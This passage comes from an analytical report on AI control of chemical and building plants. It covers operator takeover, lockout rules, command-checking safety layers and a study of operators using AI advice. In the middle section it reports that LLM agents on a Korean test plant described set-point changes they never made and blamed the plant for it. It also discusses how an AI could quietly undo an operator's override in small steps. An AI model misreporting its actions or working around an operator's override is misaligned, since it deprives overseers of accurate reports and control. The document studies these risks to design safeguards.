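The AI controlled the column for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Sakura reports that nobody took over manually and that all the product met its specification. At their previous rate, operators would have adjusted the valves 3,360 times in that period. The plant then shut down for scheduled maintenance, and the AI resumed control afterwards.

The companies report stable operation over the following year, although the outdoor temperature varied by about 40 °C between winter and summer. They formally adopted the AI in March 2023. By the time of Sakura's talk in 2026, it had been in use for more than four years without problems related to the model.

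The best-known result is a 40% cut in steam. In a footnote, Yokogawa defines the baseline as the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, whereas Donepudi and colleagues describe the 40% as a cut in steam for the whole column. By Yokogawa's definition, if only half of the column's steam went to maintaining the level, the column's total steam use would have fallen by 20%. The companies do not report how much waste heat was available before and after the change. Some saving is plausible because the AI could adjust the valves for waste heat more closely than a busy operator, but outsiders cannot check the figure.

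No independent measurements support these results. Donepudi and colleagues work for Yokogawa and its subsidiary KBC, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage of the talk.

The accounts also differ on which version of the AI produced the results. In 2023 Yokogawa announced that the same control model could remain in use after the plant was modified during the maintenance shutdown. But Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a later article with staff interviews, reports that a new and more stable version began operating in April 2022. Both statements could be true if the old model still worked and the team replaced it anyway. In that case, the 35-day run tested a version that the plant soon stopped using. A plant that cites a long record for its AI should log which versions produced that record.

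### Why operators phoned before stopping the AI

Yokogawa asked the production team whether they had worried about AI controlling a real plant. They said they had not, because the plant had safety instrumentation and "we can simply stop the AI". But one of them recalled several mobile phone calls from operators during the 35 days asking whether it was OK to stop the AI. Yokogawa does not identify the speaker, who was probably one of the team's managers.

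The interview does not include the answers to those calls. Since nobody took over manually during the run, each call must have ended with the AI still in control.

The speaker explained that operators were a little nervous at first because the AI moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. Colleagues added that a person cannot operate both valves at the same time, while the AI can. An unfamiliar move could therefore be a mistake or an improvement, and operators could not easily tell which. They had typed in the AI's values for six months and were still surprised, perhaps because they could leave out the strangest ones.

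The design of the test may also have discouraged operators from stopping the AI. According to Hasegawa, the demonstration would count as a success only if the column ran for at least 30 days under AI control alone before the maintenance shutdown. If an operator had stopped the AI halfway through, there would have been too little time to start again. Nothing in the interview suggests that managers pressed anyone to leave the AI running, but operators who knew the target had reason to ask before stopping it.

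The calls show that operators did not treat stopping the AI as a decision they could make alone. At the Richmond refinery, too, people had authority in writing to stop work but left the decision to managers. The calls are weak evidence of a bad safety culture, because phoning a colleague about a worry is sensible when there is time. On this column there usually was, since people had managed it with an adjustment every 15 minutes.

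The same habit would be dangerous on a faster process. If the coolant pump fails on the example reactor, the operator has five minutes between the alarm and the trip, and a phone call could use up most of them. ENEOS Materials' staff would like to extend the AI to the polymerisation plant downstream, where butadiene becomes rubber. Polymerisation gives off heat, so operators there may have less time for such a call.

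The interviewed staff put their confidence in the AI at "100%", and operators now feel comfortable leaving the valves to it. The AI's record may justify this trust, but the trust makes it harder for an operator to stop the AI in the future, because the operator would have to override a controller with years of good results and go against the managers who praise it.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommends writing down in advance the conditions that call for a shutdown, and a similar list would suit this column. The AI normally keeps the level within 5% of its target, so the procedure could require operators to disconnect it whenever the level is outside that band and still moving away from the target, and to phone afterwards.

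The company could also have defined success as 30 days of good product with the AI in control at least 90% of the time. Operators could then have stopped the AI for up to three days in total without causing the test to fail, and each stop would have provided evidence of how well the takeover worked.

### What a run without a takeover leaves untested

Because nobody took over, the 35 days provided no evidence that an operator could take back both valves during a disturbance and return the level to its target. On this column, "conventional DCS operation" meant adjusting the valves by hand, because conventional automation had not worked, so the fallback depends on the operators' skill.

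*AI driven solution for chemical plants is highly safe and efficacious* (Koul, 2022) reports Yokogawa's Hiroaki Kanokogi as saying that people were still very important for recovering from unexpected disturbances, and that this required knowledge or experience, which new staff took time to acquire. Tanoguchi said a year later that "the operator did not need to do anything" once the AI was running. This helps on an ordinary day, but an operator who joined the plant after 2022 may never have controlled this column for a full shift.

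Operators could practice on the simulator of the column that the company already has. The company could also schedule a few hours of manual control each month. This would use some extra steam, but operators would get used to disconnecting the AI, and engineers would find out whether switching to manual moved the valves abruptly.

The run also did not include a start-up, the phase in which the Texas City and Institute accidents happened, because it began with the column already operating and ended at a planned shutdown. The AI has stayed in use through later shutdowns, but the companies do not say who or what moves the valves while the column restarts.

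The published accounts do not record whether the rule-based limits or interlocks ever had to act against the AI. If they never did, the good results are evidence only about the AI, not the safeguards. Engineers can test the safeguards separately by feeding deliberately bad valve positions to a copy of the control logic connected to the simulator.

A record without problems is also weaker evidence than it seems. If problems occur at random at a constant rate, and none occurs during a period T, the rate is below about 3/T with 95% confidence. For 35 days the bound is 3/35 per day, or about one problem every 12 days. For four years it is 0.75 a year, or one every 16 months. The earlier risk calculation for the example reactor allowed one dangerous set point every ten years, and a plant would need 30 years without one to show with the same confidence that its rate is that low. Four years without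 problems are a reasonable basis for letting the AI keep controlling the column's level, but not for removing a trip.

### Fadhili, Borouge and Evonik Oxeno

Yokogawa has since applied the same algorithm to a larger and more hazardous process. In 2025, it and the Saudi oil company Aramco announced that several AI agents were directly controlling acid gas removal at the Fadhili gas plant. The process uses amine, a liquid absorbent, to remove carbon dioxide and highly toxic hydrogen sulphide from natural gas. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* reports that the companies trained the agents on a simulator, introduced them in three phases, and connected them to the DCS to use the plant's existing safety functions.

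Initial results were a 10 to 15% cut in amine and steam use, about 5% less power and far less manual intervention. These are again the companies' own figures, and their detailed evaluation was still under way.

The announcement does not explain how operators stop or override the agents. This is harder to design with several coordinated agents than it was at Yokkaichi, because if an operator disconnects one, the others may continue to act as if it were still adjusting its part of the process. The plant therefore has to decide in advance whether one stop command disconnects them all, so that an operator who wants to correct a single valve does not have to work this out during an upset. If agents can be disconnected individually, engineers need to test the remaining agents with each one missing.

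Honeywell's system at the petrochemical company Borouge International goes beyond routine valve adjustments. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations for Borouge International* (2026) describes a live proof of concept at Ruwais, Abu Dhabi, in which AI agents detect abnormal situations and act on the operator's behalf to resolve them. Honeywell says the platform makes "recommendations and automated decisions", which covers advisory and closed-loop AI. Operators therefore need to know in advance which actions wait for their approval.

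Honeywell also expects the platform to widen each operator's responsibilities and to let less experienced people run plants with knowledge comparable to a veteran's. This could work for the abnormal situations that the AI resolves. In those it doesn't resolve, the plant would depend on a less experienced operator with more equipment to watch, which is the opposite of what Kanokogi said recovery requires.

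Evonik Oxeno, a chemical producer, uses its AI only to advise operators. Its system, COMPAS, was already in use at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium when Evonik described it in November 2026. One application is producing 1-butene, which, like butadiene, has to be separated from hydrocarbons with similar properties. Engineers simulated more than a million operating states and trained AI models to reproduce the results in a fraction of a second. COMPAS calculates an efficient way to run the plant under current conditions, without using reinforcement learning, and shows the recommendation on a dashboard. The operator makes the final decision.

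The company reports about 6% less steam per unit of product in the first applications, and sees potential for savings of 9 to 18% in the long term. The columns and baselines differ, so the gap between 6% and Yokkaichi's 40% does not show that closed-loop control saves more. A fairer test would use one column, alternate weekly between the AI advising and the AI writing the values, and compare the steam used.

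Evonik Oxeno's arrangement gives operators the clearest authority of the four because nothing changes until a person acts. But Evonik does not report how often operators reject or change a recommendation.

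## Two cooling and air-handling plants: rules for handing control between AI and people

The companies at Yokkaichi and Fadhili have published little about how control passes between the AI and people. Engineers who test AI on cooling and air-handling plants publish far more, including who may switch the AI on, what switches it off and which commands the software rejects. A bad set point on such a plant usually wastes energy, makes a building uncomfortable or spoils an experiment, so engineers can let the AI make mistakes and count them.

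### The 2022 cooling trial

Google's data-centre operators first used an AI that only recommended cooling settings. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators found the recommendations too much work to carry out and asked whether the AI could act directly. In the next version, the local control system checked each command a second time, and a human override took precedence over anything the AI did.

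*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes using a similar algorithm at two commercial sites with Trane, a supplier of building control systems. One was a university's chiller plant, and the other cooled a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

Every five minutes the AI chose 12 values, such as a temperature set point of 40 to 52°F for each chiller and the number of pumps to run. It generated up to 100,000 permitted combinations and discarded those its model predicted would break a limit on the plant's measurements. It then usually picked the combination with the lowest predicted energy use. About one time in 20, it tried a promising combination with a less certain outcome to learn from the result. An odd value could therefore be a deliberate experiment, and an operator would need to know that before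 deciding whether to step in. On a hazardous plant, engineers should switch this feature off and let the AI experiment on a simulator.

The AI used about 9% less energy than Trane's conventional control program at one site and 13% less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the trial as two live field experiments, which is weaker evidence than a broad and lasting rollout. Trane Technologies now sells AI control built into its building automation system, and *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14 to 21% from reinforcement learning at a larger site, a working data centre.

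### Automatic exit and manual re-entry

Trane's conventional program controlled each plant by default. The AI could send values, but the plant ignored them until the building operator turned on a switch. Control returned to the conventional program if the AI broke a limit by more than a set tolerance, or if it produced no action because of a software fault or conflicting limits. The research team and Trane could also switch the AI off whenever they were uncomfortable with its values.

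After that, Trane had to turn the switch on again by hand before the AI could resume. Luo and colleagues state this rule directly after the case in which people had switched the AI off, so it may not have covered automatic exits. The rule makes sense in both cases, because an automatic exit often meant that something needed repair. Some limits contradicted each other and left the AI with no permitted action, so engineers had to work out with Trane which ones to relax. In other cases the sensor data were faulty, and the team sometimes discovered this only because the AI had exited.

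If the AI had switched itself back on, it would have encountered the same fault. Control might then have alternated between the two programs every few minutes, possibly starting and stopping chillers each time. Chillers tolerate frequent starts and stops badly, and one of the trial's limits kept them from switching on and off more than once every two hours. The "no return" option in Yokogawa's controllers applies the same reasoning to a lost signal.

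Manual re-entry reduces the savings somewhat. If the AI drops out at 2 a.m. and nobody reconnects it until 8 a.m., the plant goes six hours without a saving of roughly 10%. That loss is small, and it is worth accepting so that someone finds out why the AI dropped out.

The exit rules had to tolerate small violations because the AI could not guarantee that it would stay within all of its limits. It could always obey the 59 limits on its own actions by discarding any action that broke one. Another 24 limits applied to measurements such as water temperature, which also depend on the weather and the number of people in the building. Even the conventional program sometimes broke these, partly because engineers had set some of them too tightly. If every small violation had caused an exit, the AI would have had to give up control even when the conventional program could not have met the limits either.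 Before choosing a tolerance for another plant, engineers should check how often the existing control crosses each limit.

Sensor errors make limits harder to apply. In some cases a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the shared supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. The AI learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which gave 45°F in the pipe. This was correct and saved energy, but if a technician then recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same set point would give 47°F in the pipe, over the limit, until the AI learned the new relationship. An automatic exit would catch the error only after the water had warmed up. It would be better for the maintenance procedure to require the operator to disconnect the AI before anyone recalibrates a sensor it uses.

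The trial also used the fallback control regularly. At each site, the AI and the conventional program alternated daily for about three months, so control may have switched between them up to 90 times. Unlike the fallback at Yokkaichi, Trane's program could run the plant unaided, and engineers had tuned it before the trial.

The team excluded the two hours after each handover from the published results to keep one controller's effects out of the other's score. This is sensible for measuring energy, but data from those hours would have shown whether temperatures swung when control changed hands. A plant that repeats the method should analyse those hours separately.

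### The command check on a Korean test plant

The cooling trial's rules specify when the AI may be in control, and a newer experiment adds detailed rules for each command. *Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) describes an air-handling plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. The equipment is commercial, and several research groups use it daily. The AI agents are language models that receive a written description of the plant, read its measurements and write set points.

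Every command from an agent passes through fixed code, which the experimenters call the safety layer. It runs the checks below in order. The last five belong to a guard that the plant applies to all automated set-point changes. The right-hand column shows what each check does in the example reactor, using a starting set point of 250 °C and invented limits.

| Check | A command it would refuse on the example reactor |
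|---|---|
| Is this set point on the list allowed for the run? | Any change to the feed rate |
| Is the value within the permitted range? | 262 °C |
| Has a person written to the plant recently? | Any value two minutes after the operator has entered one |
| Is the value within the guard's absolute limits? | 262 °C, if someone had typed the permitted range wrongly |
| Is the step small enough? | 250 to 255 °C at once, if the largest step is 2 °C |
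| Is the change over the past hour small enough? | A third 2 °C step within an hour, if the limit is 4 °C |
| Is the cumulative change small enough? | 259 °C, if the limit is 8 °C from the start |
| Has enough time passed since the last change? | A second step after three minutes, if the wait is ten |

If the command passes, the code writes the value, reads it back from the plant and records the command. It records refused commands too. Reading the value back also lets the program detect when the DCS has limited its set point.

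An agent limited only to steps of 2 °C every ten minutes could still raise the reactor's set point by 12 °C in an hour, so the guard also needs the hourly and cumulative limits. The waiting time is useful because many processes respond slowly. The Korean chamber's temperature has a time constant of about three hours, so only about 5% of a change's effect is visible after ten minutes. An agent that judged the result too soon might keep raising the set point and overshoot hours later.

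The check on human writes is the hardest to implement. Operators at the Korean plant can change set points through its supervisory software or through a web page on a separate server, so the safety layer has to detect both. If it read only the web server's log, it would miss changes made in the supervisory software. This is a realistic concern, because the plant's records include a series of set-point changes that someone or something made from outside the agent's server. Joo and Kim do not explain how the layer recognises a human write or how long it then keeps the agent out.

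### Fourteen live runs

The experimenters gave the agents two tasks on the working plant. In eight runs, an agent had to raise the dew point of the air leaving the chamber to between −24 and −21 °C. It could change only the humidity set point, between 3% and 7%. In the other six, it had to change the supply-air temperature, between 15 and 21 °C, to raise the chamber's temperature by about 0.6 °C.

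The agents reached the target band in 12 of the 14 runs. All eight dew-point runs succeeded, within 15 to 21 minutes of the first accepted command. Four of the six temperature runs succeeded, after about an hour. The two failed runs began on weekdays with the chamber still warm from other users' experiments, so the band may have been unreachable. In one, the agent sent no command for three hours, and the other ended after 41 minutes.

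The safety layer received 61 commands and refused 25 of them, or 41%:

| Reason for refusal | Commands |
|---|---|
| Set point not allowed for the run | 15 |
| Cumulative change too large | 9 |
| Single step too large | 1 |

The first figure is less bad than it looks because the experimenters told the agents the goal but not which set point they could use, so the agents had to find out from the refusals. Eleven of the 15 commands tried to change the chilled-water set point, which the plant's documentation recommends adjusting together with the supply-air temperature. A knowledgeable person might have tried the same thing. The commands were reasonable in general but forbidden in this run, so a plant can't rely on an agent's knowledge of the process to keep the agent within its authority.

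The nine cumulative refusals occurred because the guard's limit on total change was too tight for the agent's target. Each 1 °C increase in supply air temperature eventually warms the chamber by 0.15 to 0.2 °C, so the 3 °C total that the guard allowed could warm it by only about 0.5 °C, while the agent had to aim for 0.6 °C. The lower edge of the band, at 0.3 °C, was still within reach, but one agent kept requesting more change until five refusals in a row ended its run. An agent with an unreachable target will keep testing the limit, so engineers should check before a run that each target is achievable within the limits.

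The agents often reported their own actions incorrectly. In at least four runs, their responses described set-point changes that they had never made. In the worst case, an agent sent no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes while its responses listed five changes, four of them with values supposedly read back from the plant. Twice it found that the set point had not moved and attributed this to the plant.

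With GLM-5.2, the open model used in most of the runs, between 24% and 68% of the factual claims in a run had no support in the data the model had just received. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the range was 4% to 19%. GPT-5.6 Sol read the plant's measurements before every response, while GLM-5.2 made many of its unsupported claims when it had read nothing. In two runs, the experimenters put the current readings into each prompt and repeated the request when the agent answered without using its tools. Unsupported claims fell to between 31% and 38%, from 47% to 59% in comparable runs, but this is still far too high for an operator to rely on the agent's claims.

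False reports from the agent are a hazard when an operator takes over, even if every command is harmless. If the agent's summary gives the reactor's set point as 252 °C when it is 258 °C, the operator may decide no correction is needed. An operator wrongly told that the plant ignored a command may send someone to look for a stuck valve. Joo and Kim recommend using the safety layer's log as the record of what happened. During a takeover, the operator's screen should therefore show the set point read from the controller and the last accepted command, and keep the agent's explanation separate.

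No person sent a command to the plant during any of the runs, so the rule that gives people precedence was never triggered. The permitted range, the hourly limit and the waiting time did not block any commands either. The runs are good evidence that the list of allowed set points and the cumulative limit work, but not of what happens when an operator and an agent disagree. The experimenters could test this with little effort by asking a colleague to change a set point at an unannounced moment in each run.

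### When the agent tries to undo the operator's change

Suppose the AI is running the example reactor at 258 °C. At 14:00 the coolant flow reading becomes erratic, so the operator lowers the set point to 250 °C. At 14:02 the AI, which still calculates that 258 °C is more profitable, tries to restore it. The result depends on the lockout rule:

| Rule | At 14:02 | At 14:30 | Next morning, if everyone has forgotten |
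|---|---|---|---|
| No lockout | The AI restores 258 °C | 258 °C | The AI is in control |
| 30-minute lockout | The layer refuses | The AI restores 258 °C | The AI is in control |
| Lockout until release | The layer refuses | The layer refuses | The reactor is still at 250 °C |

Without a lockout, the operator's decision lasts two minutes. The step and hourly limits in the earlier example would only slow the AI down. It could write 252 °C at 14:02, 254 °C at 14:12, 256 °C at 15:02 and 258 °C at 15:12. A gradual return may be worse for the operator than a sudden one, because each step is too small to attract attention.

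In BACnet, a communication standard for building automation, an adjustable value can have a list of 16 priority levels. Siemens' *Command Priorities and Priority Arrays* explains that without this list, each new command overwrites the last one, whoever sent it.

*A timed lockout* gives the operator a period without interference, but its length is hard to choose. A 30-minute lockout would be too short for the Korean chamber, where only about 15% of the effect of the operator's change would have appeared. On the reactor, 30 minutes might be enough for the temperature to settle but not for a technician to repair the flow meter. The AI would then raise the temperature while the operator was still dealing with the fault. A plant that uses a timed lockout should at least warn the operator a few minutes before it ends and make it easy to extend.

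*A lockout until release* blocks the AI's commands until a person allows them again. BACnet does this through a priority list, in which the highest-priority value takes effect, as the OPC Foundation's *3.2.1 Command Prioritization* explains. A manual operator's command has priority 8, so if the AI writes at priority 16, its value has no effect until the operator clears the one at priority 8. Switching a process controller's loop from remote cascade to automatic has a similar effect.

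The drawback is that people forget to release overrides. In *Can We Fix It Automatically?*, Lin, Pritoni and colleagues (2020) list unreleased overrides among ten common faults in building controls. One of the software companies they worked with chose to tackle this fault because it was so widespread among its clients.

A forgotten override can do harm as well as waste money. *Cultivating the Next Generation of Analytics Software*, by Granderson, Velmurugan and colleagues, describes a field test in which the air was too warm even with a chilled-water valve fully open. An override shortly after 2 p.m. partly closed the valve and made the problem worse. The software identified the override, and an operator authorised its release at about 9 a.m. the next day, after the valve had been partly closed for some 19 hours.

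Their remedy is to have software flag any override that outlasts a set time, while staff keep the final authority to release it. A hazardous plant should do the same. The operator's value stays until someone releases it, the DCS sends a reminder after an hour or two, and the crew reviews every open override at shift change. If people still forget to release an override, the reactor runs at 250 °C for a night and the plant earns a little less. If they forget about a timed lockout, it expires and the reactor heats up when its coolant supply may be failing.

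In a priority list, the AI's latest value may be stored at the lower level, so clearing the operator's command could move the set point from 250 to 258 °C at once. After release, the AI should instead restart from the value in use and approach its own target within the step limits.

An old command can also arrive late. The AI may have calculated 258 °C at 13:59, before the operator intervened, and sent it after a network delay. At one of the companies in the study by Lin and colleagues, the software reads the current value just before writing and discards the command if the value has changed since it calculated the command. This check would stop the delayed command at 14:02, but the AI could read 250 °C a minute later and calculate 258 °C again, so a plant needs the lockout as well.

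The lockout also has to cover related set points. The Korean runs showed that an agent may try any set point that its knowledge of the plant connects to its goal. An AI that is no longer allowed to raise the reactor's temperature could increase the feed rate to recover the lost production, which would add heat while the operator is trying to reduce it. An operator who takes back one set point should take back every set point that affects the same hazard, unless engineers have tested the AI without control of the first one.

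### Which rules suit a hazardous plant

Most of these rules can carry over directly to process plants. A person should switch the AI on, a clear fault should switch it off, and a person should decide when it returns. The list of allowed set points, the limits on change, the read-back and the independent log are simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly. The fallback needs more work, because a reactor cannot always return to a program that runs it unaided.

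People and AI should normally face the same interlocks. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes a coating machine whose interlocks refuse the same actions from an agent as from the operator panels. This is safer than Yokogawa's factory setting, which enforces set-point limits on people but lets programs exceed them. The limits on step size and total change should still apply only to the AI, as they do at the Korean plant, because an operator may need to make a large correction quickly.

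Simple limits don't show whether the process can follow a command. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a temperature set point that passes every rule but is unreachable because the cooling is already at its maximum. The paper suggests simulating such commands before the plant accepts them.

Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, tested this kind of check on a simulated distillation column. A language model proposed new purity set points every five minutes. The check simulated the next 30 minutes under each proposal and compared the result with nine limits. If the simulation crossed a limit, the column kept the last accepted set point.

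Under one set of conditions, the unchecked model drifted off target in 6 of 10 runs. It began to propose whatever purity the column had already reached, so the set point followed the disturbance instead of correcting it. The check accepted the early proposals because each looked safe for the next 30 minutes. It acted only when the column was close to a limit, and by then the last accepted set point had drifted too. In one case the check even rejected a proposal to return to the original target, because the simulation predicted an impossible flow.

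The check still cut the accumulated error in the worst runs from about 11.5 to 0.77. But a one-line correction to the model's instructions removed the drift in all ten runs, so fixing the cause was more effective.

Rosenthal also found that 534 of the check's 590 interventions happened because the normal purity target lay exactly on a safety limit. At one operating point, this ended all 50 runs at the first command, although the column was behaving well. A hazardous plant needs some margin between its usual set point and the check's limit. Otherwise operators will see constant refusals and ask someone to turn the check off.

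A fixed reference value is a simpler defence against slow drift. The fixed offset that Schöning and colleagues propose for a controller's output also works for set points. If the operator or a conventional program sets the reactor to 250 °C and the AI may add or subtract up to 5 °C, the result stays between 245 and 255 °C however many commands the AI sends. A cumulative limit prevents drift in the same way only if it counts from a fixed value and doesn't restart each day.

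The offset lets the AI cancel an operator's change. If the operator lowers the base value from 250 to 245 °C, the AI can add its full 5 °C and return the reactor to 250 °C without breaking any rule. The control system should reset the offset to zero whenever a person changes the base value, and hold it there until that person releases it. The 5 °C limit also means the plant gives up any profit from running further from the base value. That loss is reasonable on a reactor but perhaps too large on a chiller.

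### Why a command check is not an ESD system

A command check acts only when it receives a command. If the coolant pump fails, the reactor heats up without any command, so the check has nothing to block. The emergency shutdown system measures the temperature itself and still trips the reactor.

Refusing a command also leaves the process as it is. This may be enough for a cooling plant, but a reactor that is already overheating needs someone or something to act. A check with a 2 °C step limit would even stop the AI from lowering the set point from 258 to 240 °C if it detected the pump failure. Engineers could allow larger steps towards lower temperatures, but in some reactors a low temperature is dangerous too. It is safer for the AI to alert the operator and hand over to a tested fallback, with the trip still in place as a backup to both.

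The check is not independent of the control system either. It may run on the same server as the AI and use the same sensors and network, so one fault could disable both the AI and the check. IEC 61511 requires the ESD system to be separate for this reason. Vyas and colleagues likewise keep their agents subordinate to the existing interlocks and safety instrumented systems, even though an external program checks every proposal.

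The evidence from the live runs is also far too limited for a safety claim. Even if the Korean safety layer refused every command it should have, 25 correct refusals show with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than about 12% (3/25) of bad commands. That would not justify a risk reduction factor of 10, and the example reactor's trip has a factor of 100. Because the layer is fixed code, engineers could get much more evidence by testing it with thousands of artificial commands. Those tests would still not cover a failed pump, a stuck valve or an operator's mistake in manual mode, where commands bypass the check.

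## A simulated formaldehyde plant: what operators do with AI advice on their screens

Software can enforce permitted ranges and lockouts, but an operator still has to notice a bad value from an AI, judge it and choose a better one, relying mostly on the screens. Researchers at the Politecnico di Torino in Italy, Technological University Dublin and partner organisations have studied this with volunteers on a simulated formaldehyde plant. Because their AI only gave advice, the experiments are good evidence of how people treat a recommendation but weaker evidence of how they would supervise an AI that writes set points itself.

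### The plant, the volunteers and the screens

The simulated plant reacts methanol with air to make 10,000 kg of formaldehyde solution an hour. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes an operator's desk with three displays. One gives an overview of the plant, another shows whichever section the operator opens, and a support display shows the alarm list and, in some set-ups, procedures and AI advice. The simulator has 80 alarms, some of them deliberately irrelevant.

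Ninety-two people took part, with an average age of 25. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, and a few were doctoral candidates, professors or other staff. After 30 to 45 minutes of training, each person handled three faults, in this order:

- *Controller fault.* The pressure control on the methanol tank fails and nitrogen stops flowing in. The pump keeps drawing methanol out, so the pressure falls until the operator sets the nitrogen flow by hand.
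- *Supply fault.* The main nitrogen source fails. The operator has to switch to a backup, which takes two minutes to start, and slow the pump in the meantime.
- *Alarm flood.* A cooling system fails and the operator cannot repair it from the control room. The operator has to call a supervisor and keep the reactor from overheating until the 18th minute, while many other alarms sound.

The researchers split the volunteers among four set-ups. The first had paper procedures and an all-white alarm list. The second added colours for alarm priority, the third moved the procedures onto the screen, and the fourth added a box of AI advice. Comparing the last two isolates the effect of the AI. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) reports 47 participants for this comparison, but its groups of 23 and 25 add up to 48, the total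 given in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024).

The simulator logged every alarm and action, and the volunteers wore eye-tracking glasses and a smartwatch. After each fault they filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire, and rated their own *situation awareness*, meaning how well they understood what the process was doing and where it was heading. The researchers also asked three questions during each fault and scored the answers from 1 to 5.

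Both groups in the AI comparison rated their familiarity with control rooms at an average of 2 out of 5 (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024, *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, the journal version of their paper). The results therefore apply to novices with good technical knowledge. Experienced operators might gain less from the advice because they have seen the fault before, and they might also spot bad advice sooner.

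### How the AI chose its advice

Two models produced the advice. The main one was an *influence diagram*, a network of probabilities that also includes decisions and costs. Mietkiewicz and colleagues built it largely from physical equations, such as the gas law that relates the nitrogen in the tank to the pressure.

The diagram detects a fault by calculating whether the readings fit together:

conflict = log [ P(e₁) × P(e₂) × … × P(eₙ) / P(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ) ]

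Each e is a reading. A result above zero means the readings occur together less often than they would if unrelated. Suppose the nitrogen control is in automatic 90% of the time and the flow is low 10% of the time, but both are true only 0.1% of the time. The conflict is then log(0.09/0.001), or about 4.5. The program next tests whether a fault, such as a failed control valve, would explain the combination.

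It then predicts the state of the tank over the next ten minutes, in one-minute steps, and assigns a cost to each bad outcome, such as about $1 million for a tank explosion. For each action a, it calculates the expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) × P(h | e)

The sum runs over the possible causes h. P(h | e) is the probability of cause h given the readings e, and U(a, h) is the value of taking action a if h is the true cause. The AI recommends the action with the highest total.

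In this example, with invented numbers, the nitrogen flow is low and the AI considers two causes:

| Action | Controller has failed (80%) | Nitrogen source has failed (20%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the flow by hand | −$1,000 | −$50,000 | −$10,800 |
| Switch to the backup | −$5,000 | −$5,000 | −$5,000 |

The AI recommends the backup even though the nitrogen source is probably fine, because wrongly assuming so would be expensive. If engineers had put the loss from that mistake at $10,000 instead of $50,000, setting the flow by hand would have cost only $2,800 on average, and the AI would have recommended that instead. An operator who disagrees with the AI may therefore accept its diagnosis but dispute the cost estimates behind its advice. If the screen shows only the recommended action, the operator can't tell which of the two they disagree with.

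The influence diagram recommends ranges, such as a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 m³ an hour for the controller fault. A second model, trained by reinforcement learning to keep measurements close to their set points, narrowed this to 5.6. The screen displayed the second model's value only if it lay inside the diagram's range, and otherwise displayed the range. This is a sensible way to limit a model that nobody can fully inspect, but it gives no protection when the range is wrong.

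The researchers tested the diagram on the same faults they had designed it for. They considered it infeasible to model the whole process and built a small model specifically for the alarm flood. In the supply fault, the AI first identified the control valve as the cause and corrected the diagnosis after ten seconds, when the conflict persisted. The volunteers never faced advice that stayed wrong, which is the case where the authority to override matters most. Two of the researchers also worked for Hugin Expert, the company whose software ran the diagram.

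### Faster on simple faults, no clear gain in the alarm flood

The AI clearly made the volunteers faster on the two simpler faults. Mietkiewicz and colleagues report these average times, measured from the start of the fault. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the AI had no effect.

| Fault and measure | Without AI | With AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller fault: switching to manual | 276 s | 107 s | Below 0.01 |
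| Controller fault: correcting the flow | 339 s | 259 s | 0.07 |
| Supply fault: switching to manual | 267 s | 63 s | Below 0.01 |
| Supply fault: switching to the backup | 361 s | 155 s | Below 0.01 |
| Alarm flood: switching to manual | 190 s | 117 s | 0.14 |
| Alarm flood: last action before the temperature climbed | 788 s | 680 s | 0.08 |

Some of the gain came from the AI identifying a fault before the first alarm sounded, while the other group had to wait for the alarm or notice the trend themselves. An ordinary alarm triggered by the same mismatch between readings might have saved some of that time without recommending anything. The AI group's times also varied widely. In the controller fault, they averaged 107 seconds with a standard deviation of 131, so some volunteers acted almost at once and others took several minutes.

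Mietkiewicz and colleagues treat the last row as a response time, which would make the lower figure the better one. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), which reanalysed all four set-ups, instead treats it as a survival time, meaning how long the volunteer kept the cooling under control, out of a possible 1,080 seconds. On that definition, the AI group lost control nearly two minutes earlier on average, though the difference could be chance.

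In the supply fault, the AI group also had fewer alarms, set the pump more accurately and ended with milder consequences. But the AI did not significantly change the volunteers' failure rate in any of the three faults. In the alarm flood, its only significant effect was that volunteers acknowledged more alarms.

The sample was too small to detect a moderate effect on failures. With 21 people in each group, success rates of 50% and 30% would not differ significantly, because the gap would have to be about 30 percentage points to reach significance. The experiment therefore can't rule out either considerable help or considerable harm from the AI in an alarm flood.

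Amazu and colleagues fitted two statistical models to the data, and the models rank the set-ups differently. These are the estimated chances of success in the alarm flood:

| Set-up | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| White alarms, paper procedures | 22% | 31% |
| Coloured alarms, paper procedures | 52% | 38% |
| Coloured alarms, on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
| Coloured alarms, on-screen procedures, AI advice | 31% | 45% |

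The regression gives the AI the best result, but it has only one coefficient for the set-up, so it can detect a steady rise or fall from the most basic set-up to the fullest but not a peak in the middle. The Bayesian network can show such a peak, and puts it at coloured alarms with paper procedures. Neither column is a reliable ranking, and a plant should not cite the right-hand one as proof that AI helps in a crisis.

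Colouring the alarms has slightly better support. Volunteers with coloured alarms failed significantly less often in the alarm flood than those with white ones (p = 0.034). However, the researchers made about thirty comparisons between these two groups, so one or two results at that level could be due to chance. Still, setting alarm priorities costs far less than adding an AI, and a plant can do it first.

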